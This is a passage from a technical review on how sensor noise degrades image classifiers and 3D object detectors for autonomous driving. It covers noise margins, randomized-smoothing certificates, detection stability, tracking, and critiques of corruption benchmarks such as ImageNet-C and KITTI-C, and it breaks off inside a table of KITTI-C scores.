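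Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this also holds for nonlinear classifiers if their boundaries are flat enough. They also covered the case where the attacker can search only within $m$ randomly chosen directions. The perturbation must then be $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the minimum. With 1% of all directions available, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the minimum.

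In tests on four image classifiers, the measured length averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length when the search covered between 1% and 100% of the directions. The evidence for purely random noise, which involves only one direction, is weaker. The proof requires flatter boundaries as the number of directions falls, and a rough check supported this condition for a thousandth of the directions, which is still about 150 in a large image. Franceschi and colleagues later tested several kinds of random noise on deep networks and also found good agreement.

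High-resolution cameras are still vulnerable to noise despite the factor of 400. Independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ numbers has a total length of about $s\sqrt{d}$, so the two factors of $\sqrt{d}$ cancel. Flips therefore become common once $s$ is about as large as the distance to the boundary, which agrees with the flip formula. An attacker can spread a perturbation with a total length of about that distance over all 150,000 numbers, changing each by only about a four-hundredth of the distance, which people do not notice.

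### Errors in noise and the nearest error

The same formula also works backwards. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the share $\mu$ of noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong and calculate how far the original image lies from the nearest error. For a linear classifier the distance is

$$D = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

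where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. Suppose that 1% of copies fail at $s = 0.1$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The nearest error is then at a distance of 0.23. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} = 5.54$, more than 20 times as far away. An error rate of 1% in strong noise thus goes together with an error very close to the clean image.

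To test this on neural networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of each image's noisy copies, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the linear prediction, both for networks trained in the usual way and for those trained with added noise. Networks trained on attacked images deviated most, and their nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

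Individual images can differ considerably from the predicted distance to the nearest error. For one photograph of a panda, the model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". Based on that rate, the predicted distance to the nearest such error was 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. Noise tests with a finite number of copies can easily miss the small region containing such an error.

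A second result in the paper holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of noisy copies wrong, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $D$ of an error. A classifier can therefore be safe against small attacks on noisy images only if its errors in noise are extremely rare.

A classifier that resists small attacks is not necessarily robust to noise. Ford and colleagues found that one classifier of handwritten digits resisted such attacks but was no better than usual in noise, because its boundaries were far from flat. Training on attacked images helped against noise but cut accuracy under a severe loss of contrast from 85% to 55%. The form of the noise also matters. One network trained with Gaussian noise correctly classified 57% of strongly noisy images but only 10% of the same images saved as JPEG files, though people can hardly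 see the difference. Camera pipelines often compress images too, so a result for uncompressed noise may not hold in a vehicle.

### Smoothed classifiers and their certificate

If a classifier does well in Gaussian noise, engineers can use that noise to obtain a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. For an input $x$, the smoothed classifier outputs the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ is added to $x$. Its output provably stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

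$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $R$ is the certified radius, $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ chooses the most common class under the noise, and $p_B$ is the probability that it chooses the second most common. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method uses a lower bound for $p_A$ and an upper bound for $p_B$. With $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. If $p_A$ rises to 0.99 and $p_B$ falls to 0.01, the radius grows to 1.16.

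The proof is based on the worst-case base classifier, meaning the one with these probabilities for which the smallest perturbation would break the guarantee. In the two-class case, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. The certificate is therefore exact for linear classifiers. In the earlier example with $m = 2$, $\lVert w\rVert = 1$ and $s = 1$, the probabilities are 97.7% and 2.3%, and $R$ is 2, the true distance to the boundary.

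More noise buys a larger radius at the price of accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained base classifiers with noise on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Noise $s$ | Accuracy | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Certifying one image required 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the method then gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) applied the certificate to road signs.

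The certificate covers only weak sensor noise. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 grey levels out of 255 in 1,000 of an image's pixel values. Independent noise reaches the same radius with a standard deviation of only two thirds of a grey level, because it changes all 150,000 values. Ordinary camera noise in dim light is much stronger, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The probability $p_A$ is more informative for sensor noise because it directly measures how often the base classifier keeps its answer under noise of strength $s$.

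### What noise does inside a network

The flip formula treats noise as a random spread around an unchanged average. In a deep network, noise also moves the averages, because the network typically passes each filter's output through a function that replaces negative values with zero. For example, a filter that responds to edges outputs 0 on a plain grey surface. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 reaches that output, the function sets the negative half of the values to zero and keeps the positive half. The average rises from 0 to 0.4, as though the surface had faint edges everywhere.

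Sensor noise can shift a network's features outside the range that later layers were trained on. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which are meant to keep features in that range by subtracting a mean from each one and dividing by a standard deviation. Both numbers are fixed after training. If they come from clean data, say a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and noise raises the true mean to 0.9, the normalised feature will average 0.8 instead of 0.

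Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured such shifts on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet's test photographs with 15 artificial corruptions. The further a corruption moved the feature statistics from their clean values, the more errors the network made. Replacing the stored statistics with those of the corrupted images raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from 39.2% to 50.7% without retraining. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, reached 48.7% with just 32 images. This is good evidence that the shift causes errors, though it is not the only cause. The shift may matter less in newer models, since the replacement brought no gain in networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion images and made the largest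 one slightly worse.

Noise also creates false fine texture. In a photograph, most of the variation is in broad areas of light and dark, and fine detail is faint. Independent noise is equally strong at every scale, so it obscures the fine detail first. Averaging a 4 by 4 block of pixels reduces this noise to a quarter, but a network finds thin edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour, which increases the noise by 41%.

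Networks rely heavily on this vulnerable detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested a network on images from which they had removed everything except fine detail. The images looked almost blank to people, but the network classified more than half of them correctly. When they added perturbations of one scale at a time to ordinary images, normally trained networks were sensitive to all but the broadest perturbations. The first layer removes little of the noise. According to *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015), the early filters of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, let fine variation through along with everything else, so noise reaches the last convolutional layer.

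### Missed, false and displaced objects

A detector has to find objects as well as classify them, so noise can cause more kinds of error than a wrong class. The simplest way for a detector to miss a pedestrian is for its confidence in that detection to fall below the threshold. Suppose the confidence averages 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4. If noise makes the confidence fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.05, the detector misses the pedestrian in 2.3% of frames. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it misses her in 15.9%. These figures are the same as for the two-class decision because the distance to the threshold is equivalent to the margin.

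Noise can also create false objects by raising the confidence of background boxes above the detection threshold. Suppose a frame has 1,000 candidate boxes on empty road and hedges, with an average confidence of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.4. If noise gives the confidences a standard deviation of 0.05, a frame will contain 0.03 false objects on average, or about one every 30 frames. At a standard deviation of 0.1, each frame will contain about 23. These numbers are only illustrative, because real confidences are not Gaussian and overlapping candidates share their noise, but they show why false alarms can increase suddenly as noise grows. A shift in feature statistics can also move all confidences in one direction, so that a threshold chosen on clean data becomes too high or too low.

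Noise also shifts the bounding boxes a model reports. If the sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a pedestrian's box exceeds KITTI's limit of 0.2 metres in 4.6% of frames. KITTI requires more overlap for cars, but the box of a car 1.8 metres wide can still be off by 0.32 metres, and the same error exceeds that limit in only 0.15% of frames.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that a misplaced bounding box can lead the vehicle to misjudge a distance. They also require that, as the vehicle approaches a stop sign, the mean confidence of several detectors reach 0.75 before the vehicle is within its stopping distance and then stay above that level. A sudden drop could cause the vehicle to stop braking.

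### Flicker and how to measure it

AP scores each frame separately, so it cannot distinguish a detector that misses one pedestrian for ten frames from one that misses ten pedestrians for one frame each. It also ignores whether a box jumps about from frame to frame. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, propose a measure for this, the Stability Index. It compares the predictions for one object in two successive frames after removing the object's real movement:

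$$\text{SI} = \text{SI}_c \times \frac{\text{SI}_l + \text{SI}_e + \text{SI}_h}{3}$$

The first factor, $\text{SI}_c$, is 1 minus the change in confidence, taken as a fraction of the detector's usual range of confidences. Each of the other three is the overlap (IoU) between two boxes that differ only in location, size ("extent") or heading, respectively. A perfectly steady detection scores 1, usually written as 100%.

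A steady output can still be wrong, since a box that is always 30 centimetres too far left scores 1. The index also does not depend on the confidence threshold. If the confidence score for a pedestrian drops from 0.42 to 0.38 and the detector's scores span a range of 0.9, $\text{SI}_c$ is still 0.96, but a vehicle with a threshold of 0.4 no longer detects the pedestrian.

Wang and colleagues tested 11 detectors on 202 sequences from the Waymo Open dataset. Four of them show the pattern, with accuracy given as AP weighted by how well the headings fit:

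| Detector | Vehicles: accuracy | Vehicles: stability | Pedestrians: accuracy | Pedestrians: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 73.7 | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| PV-RCNN | 75.9 | 83.7 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| DSVT | 78.8 | 84.9 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| TransFusion | 79.0 | 82.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 |

More accurate detectors are usually steadier, although Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and stability have no evident correlation. In their results, ranking all 11 detectors by accuracy and by stability gives a rank correlation of 0.72 for vehicles and 0.93 for pedestrians, where 1 would mean the same order. The clearest exception is TransFusion, the only detector to use cameras as well as LiDAR, which had the highest accuracy for vehicles but only middling stability. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because images are a poor guide to exact positions, but TransFusion's boxes were about as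 steady as DSVT's, and it was its confidence that fluctuated more.

Every detector was less stable on pedestrians than on vehicles. Stability fell with distance and rose with the number of LiDAR points on the object, levelling off at about 125 points. The pedestrian at 30 metres in KITTI, with at most 50 points, would be well below that. Sensor noise is one cause of the instability, but the test did not separate it from changes in the scene or from computations that vary slightly between runs.

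Giving the detector several LiDAR scans at once makes its output more stable, as one would expect if part of the noise averages out. With four scans instead of one, PV-RCNN's stability rose from 85.2 to 87.5 for vehicles and from 70.2 to 75.3 for pedestrians. Penalising inconsistent errors between frames during training raised CenterPoint's stability from 80.5 to 86.0 for vehicles and from 68.4 to 73.1 for pedestrians, though its accuracy on pedestrians fell by 1.7 points.

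### What tracking repairs

Tracking smooths out much of this flicker before it reaches the planner. The usual method, the Kalman filter, takes a weighted average of each new detection and the tracker's predicted position. For example, if the detection has a weight of 0.25, and the tracker predicts a car at 30.0 metres while the detector reports 30.4, the new estimate is 30.1 metres. A lower weight on the detection suppresses more noise but delays the response when the car brakes.

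Velocity is harder to estimate from noisy data than position, because it depends on small differences between positions. Suppose a pedestrian stands still and the position of her box has an independent error of 10 centimetres in each frame. At ten frames per second, the velocity calculated from two successive frames is off by 1.4 metres per second, which is walking speed, so she may appear to be stepping into the road. Fitting a straight line through 11 frames cuts the error to about 0.1 metres per second, but needs a full second of data. Wang and colleagues show a recorded example in which shaking boxes around a stationary vehicle led to a forecast that it was about to merge into traffic. In another, a flickering detection made the tracker link the wrong boxes, which produced an abnormal velocity.

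How well a tracker bridges gaps in detection depends on whether the misses are independent. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the tracker stops tracking her after three misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing her in any given three consecutive frames would be $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. Over ten seconds, or 100 frames, the chance of at least one such gap would be about 8%.

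Misses in successive frames are usually not independent. Photon noise and range error are new in each frame, but a pedestrian's distance, her dark coat and the parked car that half hides her barely change in a tenth of a second, so the detector's average confidence in her barely changes either. Suppose one pedestrian in ten is a hard case whom the detector misses in 55% of frames, while it misses the others in 5%. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of missing a hard case in all of three given frames is 17%. Averaged over all pedestrians, that probability is 1.7%, which is 17 times the 0.1% expected if misses were independent. Nearly all the long gaps then occur for the same few people, and a tracker that can bridge only two missing frames will lose them repeatedly.

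## How robustness to noise is measured

The flip formula needs a margin and a gradient for every object, so it is a poor way to compare whole detectors. Testers usually degrade recorded data instead, run the detector on it and measure how far the score falls. The two main designs for these tests are grids and sweeps. In a grid, testers apply a fixed list of corruption types, each at a few numbered severities, and usually average the results into one score. In a sweep, they raise the strength of one kind of noise step by step and report the score at each step. Grids, which the best-known driving benchmarks use, cover many hazards and make models easy to rank, while sweeps show how much noise a model can tolerate before it fails.

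### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

The grid design comes from image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's validation photographs, giving 75 degraded versions of each. Three of the corruptions are Gaussian noise, photon noise and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, as bit errors can. The other 12 are kinds of blur, weather and digital changes such as low contrast. Models should not be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test them on corruptions they have not seen before.

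The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so every noise test also measures robustness to mild compression. Ford and colleagues found that this compression can matter a great deal.

Some corruptions are harder than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

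$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80% for Gaussian noise and 57% for changes in brightness. Its mCE is 76.7%, which means it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

But ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%, so a low mCE may only mean that a model is better in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a second measure, which counts only the errors that the corruption causes:

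$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Schneider and colleagues measured an accuracy of 39.2% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Its error rate was therefore 60.8%, 37 points higher than on clean images. Its mCE of 76.7% implies that AlexNet's error rate on ImageNet-C is roughly 79%, 36 points higher than on clean images. Corruption thus raised the two networks' error rates by about the same amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise found almost no change in relative robustness from AlexNet to ResNet, although clean accuracy had improved greatly.

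They also built a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, to measure how steady a model's predictions are. It contains series of slightly altered copies of each photograph. For noise, the test counts how often the predicted class of a noisy copy differs from that of the clean image, which directly measures the flip probability. Like the Stability Index, this count does not reflect whether a steady prediction is correct, so it cannot replace the error rate.

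### KITTI-C and nuScenes-C

Dong, Kang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, brought the grid to driving in 2023. They defined 27 corruption types with five severities each:

| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | snow, fog |
| Sensor | 10 | LiDAR noise, camera noise, missing points |
| Motion | 3 | motion blur, errors in correcting for the car's own movement |
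| Object | 8 | noise on a single object, distorted shapes |
| Alignment | 2 | camera and LiDAR out of position or out of step |

nuScenes-C uses all 27 types. KITTI-C uses 24, partly because KITTI does not provide the timestamps and vehicle positions that some of the others require. A third benchmark, Waymo-C, applies the full list to the Waymo Open dataset.

KITTI-C consists of corrupted versions of KITTI's 3,769 validation frames, because the detectors have trained on ordinary recordings and KITTI's test labels are not public. Dong and colleagues alter every frame, even if it already shows bad weather, so that all detectors are tested on the same data. With 24 types of corruption at five severities each, KITTI-C is 120 times the size of the original validation set and takes up more than 750 gigabytes.

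The strength of the noise is set out in the paper's supplement, where Dong (2023) gives these values for the mildest and harshest levels:

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR, Gaussian noise on all points | 2 cm | 10 cm |
| LiDAR, uniform noise on all points | 2 cm | 10 cm |
| LiDAR, impulse noise | 1 point in 30 | 1 point in 10 |
| LiDAR, crosstalk (Gaussian noise of 3 m) | 0.4% of points | 2% of points |
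| Camera, Gaussian noise | library level 1 | library level 5 |
| Camera, uniform noise | ±0.08 | ±0.38 |
| Camera, impulse noise | library level 1 | library level 5 |

For the LiDAR noise given in centimetres, severity 1 equals the precision that Ouster specifies for its OS1 sensor between 20 and 50 metres, and severity 5 is twice the figure for longer distances. The simulated noise shifts a point in all directions, while real range error shifts it only along the beam. The simulated noise is also equally strong at every distance, so at severity 5 a car 10 metres away gets an error of 10 centimetres, ten times what the OS1's specification allows for.

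Two kinds of noise can differ in strength even when both are reported as "10 cm". If uniform noise of 10 cm means that errors are spread evenly between −10 and +10 cm, their standard deviation is only 5.8 cm. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm is therefore a considerably harsher test.

Dong and colleagues add camera noise to finished images, so it lacks the blotches of real noise and does not vary with brightness as real noise does. They set the strength of Gaussian and impulse noise using preset levels from 1 to 5 in an image-altering software library, which have no physical unit.

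Dong and colleagues adjusted the severities so that people could still find the objects. This is a reasonable upper limit, because missing an object that nobody could see is weak evidence of a poor detector. They made an exception for two corruptions that delete whole regions of the point cloud and can leave a labelled car with no points. A LiDAR-only detector is then penalised for missing a car that is absent from its data. They kept these cars in the test because detectors with a camera can still find them.

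*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) uses 25 corruption types and six severity levels for LiDAR, while *Robo3D* uses eight types and three levels. Severity 3 is therefore the strongest level in *Robo3D* but only a middle level in the 2022 benchmark.

### Relative corruption error and the robustness ratio

KITTI-C and nuScenes-C summarise a detector with two numbers. The first, $\text{AP}_{\text{cor}}$, is its average precision under corruption, averaged over all severities and then over all corruption types. The second is the relative corruption error (RCE), the percentage of clean AP that the detector loses:

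$$\text{RCE} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{AP}_{\text{cor}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

Despite its name, RCE has little in common with ImageNet-C's Relative CE, because it is calculated without AlexNet or any other reference model.

Take a detector A with a clean AP of 85.92 and a corrupted AP of 73.65. It loses 12.27 points, and 12.27/85.92 gives an RCE of 14.3%. Now compare it with an invented detector B:

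| Detector | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.92 | 73.65 | 14.3% |
| B | 80.00 | 70.00 | 12.5% |

A detector can have a better relative corruption error (RCE), meaning that it loses a smaller share of its average precision (AP) under corruption, and still detect worse on both clean and corrupted data. On KITTI-C, for example, the LiDAR detector SECOND has a slightly better RCE than PV-RCNN, 13.65% against 13.99%, but a lower AP both with and without corruption.

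RCE can also improve when a detector performs no better on corrupted data. Suppose a new training method lowers A's clean AP to 82 and leaves its corrupted AP at 73.65. Its RCE falls from 14.3% to 10.2%, even though the method has only made the detector worse. A claim that a method makes a detector more robust therefore needs both AP values as well as the RCE. RCE is more useful for comparing corruptions on a single detector, because the clean AP is then constant.

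The robustness ratio is the same comparison turned around. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) defines it as performance under corruption divided by clean performance:

$$R = \frac{\text{AP}_{\text{cor}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

For detector A, $R$ is 0.857. Since RCE equals $100(1 - R)$, the ratio has the same weakness.

*On the Robustness of 3D Object Detectors* (Albreiki, 2022) also applies corruption error to 3D detection, using scans of indoor scenes and replacing the error rate with mAP. Unlike the error rate, mAP rises as performance improves, so the results need to be read with some care.

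Even the plain corrupted AP is not always comparable between detectors. On KITTI-C, LiDAR-only detectors are tested on 19 corruptions, camera-only detectors on 12, and detectors that use both sensors on all 24. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against comparing averages across these groups and instead compare detectors one corruption at a time.

### Rare and common corruptions count the same

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy when each corruption occurs as often as it does in the real world. Nobody had those frequencies, so their metric, mean corruption error (mCE), weights all 15 corruptions equally. The corruption grids used in driving benchmarks also give each corruption equal weight.

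The choice of weights can decide which detector wins. Imagine two detectors tested in sensor noise and snow:

| Detector | AP in noise | AP in snow | Equal weights | Snow 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80 | 40 | 60 | 78 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 65 | 69.5 |

Detector D scores better with equal weights, but detector C scores much better for a fleet that drives through snow 5% of the time. Neither weighting shows which detector is safer, because crashes may be far more likely in snow.

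Equal weights also let the most damaging corruptions dominate the average. If a LiDAR detector loses 38 points of AP in snow, its average over 19 corruptions falls by two points, while a loss of two points to range noise lowers the average by only 0.1. Corruption error reduces this problem by dividing by AlexNet's error, which is also high under hard corruptions, but RCE has no such correction. A detector's overall RCE on KITTI-C is therefore weak evidence about sensor noise, and the separate results for each noise type are much more informative.

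Researchers disagree about which hazards are realistic. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* covers seven cases, including a dirty lens, missing camera images and sensors that are out of sync. None of them is sensor noise in the strict sense, and the paper dismisses noise added to pixels and LiDAR reflections as something that almost never happens on the road. That claim is too strong, because every measurement contains noise, but it is a fairer criticism of tests that use much stronger noise than a working sensor would produce. The paper acknowledges that its own cases are also rare, but it applies them to the whole dataset to test detectors under extreme conditions.

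### Rankings change with severity

Averaging results over severities hides the severity at which a detector starts to fail. The practice is still common. For example, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) gives its KITTI-C and nuScenes-C results as averages over severities 1 to 5.

The flip formula shows how this can mislead. Classifier E has a margin of 2 on every object, while classifier F has a margin of 6 on 90% of objects and 0.2 on the rest. With $\lVert w\rVert = 1$, their error rates are:

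| Noise $s$ | Classifier E | Classifier F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| Average | 9.1% | 4.5% |

F has the better average, but E makes about half as many errors as F in the weaker noise. If a vehicle rarely encounters noise as strong as $s = 2$, E is the better choice.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found such reversals in real classifiers. They generated pictures of ImageNet objects and trained small add-ons to the image generator that could gradually increase one property, such as the amount of snow or the resemblance to a painting. A filter removed most of the pictures in which the object had turned into something else. They then tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 such changes at several strengths.

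A standard vision transformer (ViT) performed better than the other architectures when the painting style was applied weakly and worse when it was applied strongly. For the cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every strength. All 14 changes are styles or weather conditions, so the results show that rankings can depend on severity but not how often this happens with sensor noise.

Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength of an effect, such as snow, at which a classifier mislabels it. Most failures under the cartoon style came at about the same strength, while failures in snow built up gradually. Two classifiers with the same average accuracy can therefore behave quite differently as conditions worsen.

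Sensor noise of the same strength may cause an error in one copy of an image but not in another, so a tester could define the failure point as the noise level at which a detector misses an object in 10% of noisy copies. For a two-class linear classifier with a margin of 2 and $\lVert w\rVert = 1$, that level is $s = 1.56$.

A brief sweep of severity levels can also show that testing one level is enough. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* first tested delayed sensor data at nine levels, defined by the percentage of stuck frames. Performance fell linearly as that percentage rose, so the final benchmark includes only the 50% level.

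### Noise sweeps in other sensing tasks

Sweeps are used for many sensors outside driving. Three examples show what a sweep can reveal and how easily it can go wrong.

Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Imperfect*, tested a network that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensors worn on the body. They measured noise by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

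$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $P$ is power, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude. At 20 dB the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, at 0 dB their powers are equal, and at −20 dB the noise has 100 times the power of the signal. The sweep covered six datasets at seven levels between −20 and 20 dB.

The results are strange. Performance hardly changed on two datasets and fell slightly on two others, mainly at 10 and 20 dB, where the noise was weakest. On the remaining two it rose significantly, especially at −20 and −10 dB. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network can extract useful information from noisy signals, but that is hard to believe when the noise is ten times as large as the signal. Noise in the training data might explain some of the improvement, and an accidental reversal of the scale would fit both the drops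 at weak noise and the gains at strong noise, but the paper confirms neither. The problem is visible because the results are reported at each of the seven noise levels; an average over them would have made the network look robust.

Decibels also have a drawback, because they measure noise relative to the signal. Jogging shakes a sensor far more than sitting does, so it produces a stronger signal. If testers scale the noise to each recording separately, they add much more to the jogging recording than to the sitting one, although a real sensor's electronic noise would be about the same in both.

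Khemani and Qureshi (2026), in *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles*, present a sweep for software that predicts whether a vehicle needs maintenance. They score it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the two classes. Each value is the mean of five runs:

| Noise $\sigma$ | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.887 |
| 0.25 | 0.888 |
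| 0.5 | 0.879 |
| 1.0 | 0.848 |
| 1.5 | 0.794 |
| 2.0 | 0.740 |
| 3.0 | 0.665 |

F1 barely changes up to $\sigma = 0.5$, then falls steadily, losing a quarter of its value by the strongest noise level. The mean of the seven values, 0.814, would not show this pattern.

What Khemani and Qureshi call sensor noise is probably label error. In their simulated data, a formula turns each vehicle's condition, driving style and surroundings into a risk score, and the vehicle counts as needing maintenance if its score passes a threshold. The paper describes adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ to the risk score before the threshold is applied, and gives the same value as the baseline of the sweep. If the sweep varies this noise, the sensor readings stay exact while the correct answers become more random, so even perfect software would score worse. The result also does not support the paper's forecast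 of an F1 between 0.848 and 0.879 in real use. That forecast assumes typical sensor noise of 0.5 to 1.5, but $\sigma$ on the risk scale cannot be compared with the noise of a thermometer or a brake sensor. Even on the paper's own figures, the lower end of the range should be 0.794, the score at $\sigma = 1.5$.

The third sweep comes from shape sensing. In *A Novel Method with Encoder-Decoder for Cross-Sensor Adaptation in Surface Shape Sensing*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) attached six strain sensors to a flexible plastic sheet and trained a network to infer the sheet's shape from the sensor readings. They added random noise at levels from 0% to 30% of the size of the readings and evaluated 100 test sets at each level.

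The error grew with the noise, as expected. Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of the network, one of which was trained by meta-learning to adapt to many simulated sensor arrays. The average errors of the two were close at each noise level, but the version with meta-learning varied less from one test set to the next. Detecting such a difference requires repeated tests. KITTI-C is exactly 120 times as large as the original data, so it has only one noisy copy of each frame for each type and severity. It therefore cannot be used to measure how much a detector's result for a given frame depends on the particular draw of noise.

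### Calibrated noise for driving tests

Driving tests would be easier to interpret if they stated the noise in units that engineers can measure on a real sensor. For LiDAR this would take little work, since the values are already in centimetres. Testers could apply the error along the beam, let it grow with distance as in the manufacturer's specification, and then increase it from the specified value to several times that. They would also have to remove weak returns.

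For cameras, the natural unit for noise severity is the number of electrons per pixel, together with the read noise and the gain. Current severity levels leave the electron count unclear, but it can be roughly estimated. On a scale from 0 to 1, uniform noise of ±0.08, the mildest level in KITTI-C, has a standard deviation of 0.046. This gives a mid-grey pixel with a value of 0.5 a signal-to-noise ratio of 11. Gamma correction with an exponent of 1/2.2 shrinks relative differences by a factor of 2.2, so the ratio before that step was about 5. With a read noise of 3 electrons, this corresponds to a signal of 31 electrons.

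Severity 1 is thus already about as noisy as the night-time road scenes for which Liu, Shah and Wandell estimated a few dozen photons per pixel. Severity 5 corresponds to about 4 electrons, although the conversion is crude for noise this strong. Both figures ignore noise reduction in the camera. They suggest that a detector's average score for camera noise on KITTI-C reflects its performance at night and in near darkness much more than in daytime.

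The sweep by Pais and colleagues, from about 1,000 electrons down to 3, is close to such a test. Raising the gain restored most of the lost mAP, so the description also has to include the gain. For radar, testers could state the rise of the noise floor in decibels, as Longman and colleagues did.

Calibrated units would also make it easier to weight noise levels by how often they occur. A fleet operator can log how many electrons its cameras collect on real journeys, but cameras do not record a level such as "severity 3". Suppose that 80% of the people a vehicle encounters are lit as in the brightest step of the Pais sweep, 15% are at 33 electrons and 5% at 11. With the gain raised, the weighted mean mAP is about 28%, compared with 29% in bright light. The average drops only slightly because few of these people are in the dark. At 11 electrons mAP is 24%, so an operator would need the whole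 curve as well as the average.

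## What driving benchmarks show, and whether real recordings agree

The best-known driving benchmarks give separate scores for noise and weather, which show how harmful noise is compared with other corruptions, at least in simulation. They do not give noise levels in calibrated units.

### Noise and weather on KITTI-C

Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, list KITTI-C scores for several detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, as a baseline for a module that repairs damaged features. The scores are AP for cars at KITTI's moderate level, averaged over the five severities:

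| Corruption | Focals Conv-F | MVX-Net | EPNet | LoGoNet | RoboFusion-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.92 | 78.59 | 82.72 | 85.04 | 88.04 |
| LiDAR, Gaussian noise | 81.45 | 72.20 | 60.88 | 61.85 | 76.56 |
| LiDAR, uniform noise | 85.21 | 77.37 | 79.24 | 82.94 | 85.05 |
| LiDAR, impulse noise | 85.98 | 78.32 | 81.63 | 84.66 | 85.26 |
| Camera, Gaussian noise | 81.37 | 70.48 | 80.64 | 84.29 | 82.16 |
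| Snow | 34.56 | 27.29 | 34.58 | 51.45 | 85.29 |
| Rain | 41.99 | 43.85 | 36.27 | 55.80 | 86.48 |
| Fog | 45.08 | 63.03 | 44.35 | 67.53 | 85.53 |

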